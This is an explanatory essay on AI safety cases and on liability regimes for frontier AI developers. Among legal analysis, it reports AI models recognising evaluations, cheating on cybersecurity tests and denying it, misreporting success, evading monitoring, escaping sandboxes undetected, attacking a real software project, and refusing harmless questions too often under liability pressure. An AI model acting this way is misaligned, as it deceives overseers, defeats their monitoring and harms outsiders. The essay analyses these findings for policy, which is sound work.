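Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea of a safety case to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it could do harm. The developer could also rely on the judgment of other, trusted AI systems. The same year, researchers at AISI and elsewhere wrote a template for the first of these arguments, applied to cyberattacks.

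The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models improve. Once a model has broken into computers, its developer can hardly argue that it is unable to do so. The developer then has to rely on its controls or on the model's good behaviour.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to a safety case. Its section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, makes eight claims. Among them are that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's precautions would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if it had gone unnoticed. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

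Anthropic supports the second of these claims with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It is more confident in the conclusion than in any one of these arguments, which is reasonable only if they could not all fail for the same reason. For example, if models behave better when they recognize a test, both the company's tests of the current models and its experience with earlier ones are less reliable.

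In Anthropic's report, the company's own model, Claude, reviews the risk assessment. This is unusual because the assessment is an argument about whether Claude can be trusted. The more important difference from an offshore safety case is that, as with the Nimrod, no outside regulator has to accept the argument before the company can go ahead.

### Tests that the model recognizes

When AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this without being convinced of it, and may behave no differently when it suspects a test. But if it does behave differently, good results are much less informative.

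Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 5% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 0.3%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its real work, it will misbehave in about 4.5% of that work, fifteen times the measured rate. The developer could separately study the tests in which the model suspected nothing, but 1,000 tests would include only 40 of these, with about two cases of misbehaviour.

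Anthropic tries to measure this by examining the model's internal activity. In one set of tests, it found that awareness of being tested was connected to a particular choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company does little to estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

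After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI test in July, newer Claude models behaved better in replays of the incident. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A developer can't reliably find out whether a model cheated by asking it. AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 475 cybersecurity runs each, and all five tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1% (茄子, *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高*, 2026). Most would not admit it afterwards (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). The true rates may be higher, since the program that looked for cheating could have missed some.

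A developer can still learn something from tests if it treats good and bad results differently. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed that no real people were involved. A model that attacks people whenever it wrongly thinks they are simulated is dangerous to real people.

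Developers can also examine real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 sessions in which agents wrote software for actual users. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. Studying real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it provides evidence only after people have started using the model.

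### When no known precaution is enough

In November 2026, Axios reported, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safely released (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some sources said the most advanced models were in some cases impossible to contain or control even during internal testing (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*). Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products to a limited group, or stop training more powerful models. Neither company had announced plans to do any of these.

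A careful AI developer would be able to show that managers received each serious objection from employees, answered it in writing and did not punish the person who raised it. In a lawsuit, employees' internal messages could help a claimant show that the harm was foreseeable. Anonymous sources cannot establish that a model is dangerous, however, and when they say "many" employees object, they could mean a small share of the staff.

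Under the code, a developer whose model poses unacceptable risks may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has made those risks acceptable. The code makes no exception for the cost of waiting. Negligence law can reach the same result. In *Bolton v Stone*, Lord Reid remarked that if a club cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all.

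The Hand formula treats a delay like any other precaution. Suppose releasing a model now carries a 1 in 500 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and six more months of work would halve that chance. The delay would remove $1 billion of expected harm. Releasing now would be a breach if the delay cost $600 million in lost profits and benefits to users, but not if it cost $3 billion. The British test might still require the $3 billion delay, because a cost three times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. Nobody can calculate the 1 in 500 figure, so the result may depend on which side has to prove it.

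Delay helps little if researchers make no progress in the meantime. Limiting access to vetted customers helps against criminals and gives software companies time to fix flaws that the model can find. It helps less against a model that misbehaves on its own. Not building the model is the only choice that also removes the risk of theft or escape, but it gives up all the benefits, including any medical discoveries.

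The argument that a less careful rival would build the same model anyway is a poor answer to a claim of breach, just as a driver cannot defend speeding by saying that everyone else speeds. It might help a developer on causation, but it is a better argument for a law that restrains all the companies at once.

### Use inside the company

Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe. Staff may give an internal model access to valuable code and computers, and fewer outsiders can notice a problem.

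The code covers internal use, but less strictly than release. A developer's framework must take account of models it is developing or using, and its duty not to proceed with unacceptable risks applies to them too. But the developer has until the day a model goes on the market to complete a full assessment and report to the AI Office. A model that it never puts on the market might get only the lighter tests that the code requires throughout development.

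Outside evaluators have the same timing problem. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the break-in happened much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, with the same access as employees. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the timing of the break-in supports it.

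Early in 2026, four companies let METR assess their best internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), the companies could redact particular claims, and any of them could have dropped out at any point without the public knowing. A company can cite such a review as evidence of care, but because it can leave quietly, the review is much weaker evidence than an inspection it cannot refuse.

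Inside a company, the main safeguard is often another program that watches what the model does. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. In one experiment, researchers asked models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try to escape from the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, as 凤凰网科技 reported. Overall, about one run in six ended in an undetected escape. The monitor saw only the model's actions, not its written reasoning, and the model's safeguards were off, so the experiment measured what the model could do, not how often it would try. A developer that relied on a similar monitor would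 now need to show that it had tested the monitor against its latest model.

### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take most of the precautions that would otherwise be available after release, such as monitoring how people use the model, closing a criminal's account or recalling the copies. Users can also retrain the model, often for little money, so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The developer therefore has to take nearly all of its precautions before release.

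The code requires safeguards that suit how a developer distributes its model and that withstand attacks that retrain it. A careful developer would retrain the model for harmful purposes as a test and decide whether to release it based on how dangerous that version was. It could also offer the model through its own servers first, which the code suggests, and publish the weights only after some months of monitoring. Neither step would reveal abilities that people discover years later with better tools.

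Supporters of open weights point out that outside researchers can study these models closely and that customers can run them without sending private data to the developer. How much danger an open model adds also depends on how it compares with those criminals can already download. In Gray Swan's cheating test, open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but the two models with the highest cheating rates were closed.

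The code uses a similar comparison to relax its security rules. Under the code, a developer need not protect a model's weights if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. By publishing a model, one company can therefore end its rivals' duty to protect weaker models from theft. The exemption makes sense if the published model is better at everything, but a model that is weaker overall might still be better at designing viruses. A developer relying on the exemption should be able to show that it compared the two models on each dangerous ability.

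## Should developers pay for catastrophes even when they took care?

A developer could take every step in the EU's code of practice and still release a model that helps someone start an epidemic. If the developer had been careful, the victims would have no claim in negligence, but under strict liability it would still have to pay them. The choice between these rules became more pressing in October 2026, when the Trump administration endorsed legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety but left open who would pay (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

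### The case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI to dynamite and pet tigers in *Your AI Breaks It?*, because reasonable precautions leave a large risk in all three cases. A developer that has to pay for that remaining risk has a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of, and to keep a model off the market if it would earn less than the expected harm.

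Economists often illustrate this second effect with driving. A truck driver who takes a long, scenic route to the shops endangers more pedestrians than one who takes the short route. Few judges would call that careless, so negligence law gives the driver no reason to switch routes. Strict liability would, because the driver would pay for the extra accidents. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil applied this argument to AI in a July 2026 manuscript. Some failures come from behaviour that scientists cannot currently predict or prevent, so a court could not name a precaution that the developer should have taken.

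Under strict liability, victims also don't have to prove fault. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, counts the need to prove it as one of the two main weaknesses of current law. Porcaro (2026) points out in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that judges and juries would not have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care was.

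Porcaro thinks courts could hold developers liable even when they took care, without a new statute, by treating advanced AI as ultrahazardous (also called abnormally dangerous). Porcaro's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face and other services by OpenAI's models. But OpenAI had tested an advanced model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible. That looks more like poor care than a danger that care cannot remove, and negligence law can deal with poor care.

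Courts would have other reasons to hesitate to apply this rule. Porcaro concedes that they usually reserve it for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, not stolen data. Weil argues that training frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power, but expects a dispute over whether a large risk remains when developers take care. Ramakrishnan replies that the activity will look more common as more companies build models with dangerous abilities. American courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them.

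### Two model bills

A legislature could avoid these doubts by writing strict liability into a statute. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted two bills for American states, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* and *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It published its summary of the first, Tsalidis (2026), *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, on 24 July. The table compares the texts of the two bills.

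| | Catastrophic harm bill | Product liability bill |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers liability | At least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries, over $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Harm from a defective model, with no minimum size |
| What the victim must prove | That the model caused the harm | That the model was defective and caused the harm |
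| Who pays | Developers that have used over 10²⁶ operations in a training run and helped to build or release the model | Developers, distributors and deployers that helped to cause the harm |
| Defences it rules out | The model acted autonomously or unexpectedly | The same, and compliance with regulations or industry standards is not enough |
| Published weights | The developer is liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years | The developer stays liable for changes it should have known the release would enable |

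The catastrophic harm bill adds up deaths from all of one developer's models over twelve months. It could therefore cover 100 deaths from a model's medical mistakes in different hospitals, which California's SB 53 would not. The families would still have to prove that the model caused each death. If the model caused only 99 deaths, they would have to rely on ordinary tort law, which the bill leaves in place.

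The bill is less clear about whether developers are liable when criminals use their models. It covers catastrophes "caused by" a model, and a developer would argue that a terrorist who used its model had caused the attack. The bill exempts deployers and users, and developers cannot use contracts to make their customers pay for catastrophes.

The product liability bill is closer to negligence than its title suggests. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider how the developer tested it, how well the developer protected its weights, and whether people could realistically have stopped the model in time. Developers would have to keep records for six years. If any were missing, the court could assume they would have counted against the developer.

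### Would developers hold back useful abilities?

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but could not charge for all the good they do. Suppose a medical model saves 1,000 lives a year but causes ten deaths a year by suggesting plausible but wrong diagnoses. The developer took care and earns $50 million a year from the model. If it owed $10 million for each death, it would lose $50 million a year and withdraw the model, and 990 more people would die each year.

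Strict liability could also have a subtler effect. A developer has to decide, for example, how freely its model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If it must pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves, it will make the model refuse too often. Under negligence law, it pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

Weil responds that governments should subsidize AI work that benefits outsiders, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change what the developer gains or loses by answering a particular question. A subsidy for each useful ability would change it, but would require expertise that few governments have.

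Another response is to limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which abilities qualify. If attacking a power grid without human help counts, it is unclear whether finding flaws in sophisticated software, or even in simple software, also does. The Future of Life Institute's first bill partly avoids this problem by setting a minimum amount of harm, so the developer in the medical example would owe nothing under it for ten deaths. But if ten times as many people used the model, it would save 10,000 lives and cause 100 deaths, and its developer would be strictly liable. Removing the rule that adds up separate deaths would solve this, but the bill would then not cover large harms that happen gradually.

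Negligence law can also discourage useful products, because juries make mistakes and even a successful defence costs money. But the problem is smaller than under strict liability, because judges can dismiss whole categories of claims by ruling that no duty exists. Strict liability gives courts no equivalent way to weigh a model's benefits.

### Can releasing a model be careless in itself?

Ramakrishnan also rejects Weil's claim that negligence law cannot cover the decision to release a dangerous model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can breach its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. A court could apply the same reasoning to a model. In each case Ramakrishnan found, the developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and no developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour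 was impossible to predict or prevent.

This is a good answer for a model that clearly should not have been released. It is weaker for a model that millions of people rely on but that carries a small chance of disaster. A jury may be reluctant to find that releasing such a model was wrong. Under strict liability, it could make the developer pay without deciding that question.

### When the harm is bigger than the company

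If a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, it can pay for at most a tenth of it. A precaution that removed a 1 in 1,000 chance of that disaster would prevent $1 billion of expected harm but save the company only $100 million, so the company would have no financial reason to spend $200 million on it. The company would also have no financial reason to prefer a release that risked $1 trillion of harm to one equally likely to cause $5 trillion, since either would bankrupt it.

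Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law works better than strict liability, because a careful company can avoid liability altogether. In one example, a company with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payout if liable | Total expected cost if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
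| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the basic programme is cheapest for the company, at $60 million. Under negligence law, if courts considered the advanced programme careful enough, the company could spend $50 million on it and owe nothing after an accident, so it would choose the advanced programme.

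But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive programme, because spending another $150 million would remove $800 million of expected harm. If courts enforced that standard, the company would have to spend $200 million to escape liability, so it would do better to run the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. Negligence law therefore loses its advantage when proper care is expensive, and Ramakrishnan accepts that insolvency remains a severe problem under either rule.

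The incentives could get worse after a first disaster. A developer that expects to lose everything in court has little more to lose, so it might race to build a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### The incentive not to look

A company may prefer not to know about a danger if that knowledge could later count against it, as in the Japanese nuclear industry. Under strict liability, what the company knew matters less, although it could still increase the damages. But evidence that the product caused the harm becomes a greater threat to the company, because it can no longer defend itself by showing that it was careful.

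Ramakrishnan applies this to a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, the logs may later help victims prove that a criminal used it, but there may be no such evidence if anyone can download the model. Both liability rules therefore give the developer a reason to publish the weights, even though that is riskier. Under negligence law, a jury might at least find that choice careless.

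Legislatures could try to counter these incentives. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that failed to discover and disclose the harm it caused, or that never hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if the company had no such evaluators, or had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used. Liability for omitting a precaution would give companies a reason to copy each other's best safeguards, but perhaps also to keep their own secret.

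Ramakrishnan doubts that any of this would be enough. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for regulating AI through tort law because highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged. Now that these abilities are emerging, Ramakrishnan wants the law to require developers to investigate risks, and independent experts to check that they do.

### Three ways to cover the shortfall

#### Compulsory insurance

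A legislature could require developers to buy insurance before they release a model. If a company worth $100 billion had a $50 billion policy, $150 billion would be available to pay for a $1 trillion loss, or 15% of it. An insurer might also inspect the developer and charge it less for taking better precautions. If the premium did not depend on precautions, insurance could make the developer less careful, because the insurer would pay for some of the loss.

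Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. Ramakrishnan adds that general-purpose models are unusually hard to insure because people can misuse them in many ways. Even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the worst cases, as Anthropic has warned investors.

#### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's most distinctive proposal would let people sue over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic" (AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, 2024). The victims of a smaller accident would receive punitive damages, on top of compensation, to reflect the larger disaster the developer had risked.

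Suppose that for every $1 trillion catastrophe there are likely to be 100 near misses of the same kind, each causing $100 million of harm. A company worth $100 billion could not pay the last $900 billion of damages for the catastrophe. A court could add a hundredth of that sum, $9 billion, to the damages for each near miss. The company would then have a reason to prevent the whole $1 trillion of harm, and it could survive each payment.

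However, nobody knows how many near misses to expect, and a catastrophe might come without any. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in this example they are 90 times as much. The proposal would also greatly strengthen developers' incentive not to look for near misses, since a developer that discovered one might owe $9 billion. If a near miss hurt nobody and damaged nothing, there would be no victim to sue.

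#### Shared liability

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes that if one frontier developer could not pay the full cost of a catastrophe, the others should pay the rest. The proposal is based on the American system in which insurers cover the claims of a competitor that fails. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, perhaps under a formula based on their computing power and AI revenue.

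Suppose five developers are each worth $100 billion, and one causes $300 billion of harm. It pays $100 billion, and the other four pay $50 billion each if they are equally risky. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to monitor one another before any harm occurs and to share safety techniques. Friedman notes that many large American law firms already insure each other even though they compete. But if the harm were $1 trillion, all five developers would go bankrupt and victims would receive at most half of their losses.

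A careful company might also object to paying for a careless one. Computing power and revenue mostly measure size, so doubling its safety team would not reduce the company's share. Regulators could add a measure of care to the formula, but they would have to agree on one. The scheme could also leave companies unable to predict what they might owe, unlike the American nuclear pool, which charges each large reactor the same amount up to a fixed limit.

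### Protection in exchange for care

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes rewarding developers for taking care instead of making them pay for harm. Under his *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the government would authorize several private bodies to oversee developers that chose to join. If a body certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care, people could not sue the developer in tort over its customers' misuse of its models.

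Ball argues that private bodies could adapt faster than a government regulator, and that competition would show which methods worked. These bodies would examine the whole company, including its internal models and security, so they would not have to start again with each new model. Developers could also use them to exchange safety information when sharing it directly might break antitrust law. This would also help Friedman's scheme, since companies can hardly watch one another without exchanging information.

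Competition could also make the bodies lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many of the highest ratings proved far too generous. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this kind of competition, but the government would need enough expertise of its own to notice when a body is too lenient.

If a certified developer was careful, a negligence claim against it should fail even without the protection. The protection matters most when a jury would wrongly have found the developer careless, or when the certifier wrongly found it careful. In the second case, someone injured in a cyberattack could sue only the attacker, who may be unknown or unable to pay. Under a milder rule, courts would presume that a certified developer was careful but let victims prove otherwise.

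Courts would also have to distinguish misuse by a customer from a malfunction of the model. If a customer tells an agent to make money and it robs a bank, the developer would call this misuse, but the bank would argue that the model malfunctioned.

A California bill, SB 813, proposed a similar exchange in 2025 but stalled in committee. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act (2025) would protect developers who publish technical details of their models from some lawsuits over errors by professionals who use AI, such as doctors. Publishing information is a much weaker condition than meeting a heightened standard of care. Even *How Should AI Liability Work?*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, grants that people who want liability to create a "race to the top" in safety "have a point".

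### Has liability made other industries safer?

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and it is mixed. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Kessler and McClellan found that when US states limited malpractice claims, hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. This suggests that fear of lawsuits had led doctors to order treatment that did little good. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber studied military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatients by about 5%, without measurable harm.

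Zabinski and Black found in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022) that hospital safety generally got worse in five states after they capped some malpractice damages, compared with states that did not. But most of the studies that Mello and colleagues reviewed in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020) found no link between the risk of being sued and patients' deaths.

Evidence about doctors is an imperfect guide to how AI developers would respond to liability. Insurance pays most malpractice damages, and premiums often depend little on a doctor's own record, so liability may have more effect on a company that pays its own damages. The studies also concern frequent harms to one patient at a time, so they cannot show whether liability prevents rare disasters. The findings on unnecessary treatment do support Ramakrishnan's worry about models that refuse harmless questions,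 since both are ways of avoiding blame that leave somebody else worse off.

Vaccines are another cautionary example. Since the 1980s, American law has sent most vaccine injury claims to a compensation programme instead of the manufacturers. According to research that Ramakrishnan cites, this protection revived the vaccine market. Unlike Ball's plan as described above, the programme gave injured people another way to claim compensation.

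Lawsuits may also improve safety by revealing information. Ramakrishnan cites a study of car recalls in which victims' lawyers helped uncover defects, and other studies in which damage to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money it had to pay. This favours negligence over strict liability, because lawyers who must prove fault have more reason to investigate what a company knew.

### Where the law stands

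Congress had several liability proposals before it by the autumn of 2026 but had passed none of them by early December.

- **The AI LEAD Act** (2025) would let people sue developers under federal product liability rules. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects.
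- **Senator Blackburn's draft** (March 2026) would combine a duty of care with claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, and would displace state AI rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.
- **The Hawley–Murphy bill** would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in criminal as well as civil law, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
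- **The CLAIM Act**, a draft that Representative Lori Trahan released on 7 October, would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

The last two address agents that attack outsiders. Experts cited in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) warned that existing US law may not cover such agents. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law does cover them, but a statute would settle the point without years of appeals.

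Federal action could also remove liability. In 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argued that differing state liability rules would hold back innovation and hurt small developers. Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that the ban could remove emerging forms of accountability and leave no regulation in their place.

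The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make manufacturers of defective software pay for deaths, physical injuries, medically recognized psychological harm and some damage to property and data, even if they took care. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a patient injured when a model disabled a hospital's computers might recover damages, but the hospital could not.

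The claimant must normally prove the defect. But if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This presumption goes further than Ramakrishnan's basic malfunction doctrine, under which the jury decides whether to infer a defect.

The directive still falls short of full strict liability. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Victims might therefore get no compensation if no existing test could have revealed a model's dangerous behaviour, which is the case that most concerns Weil.
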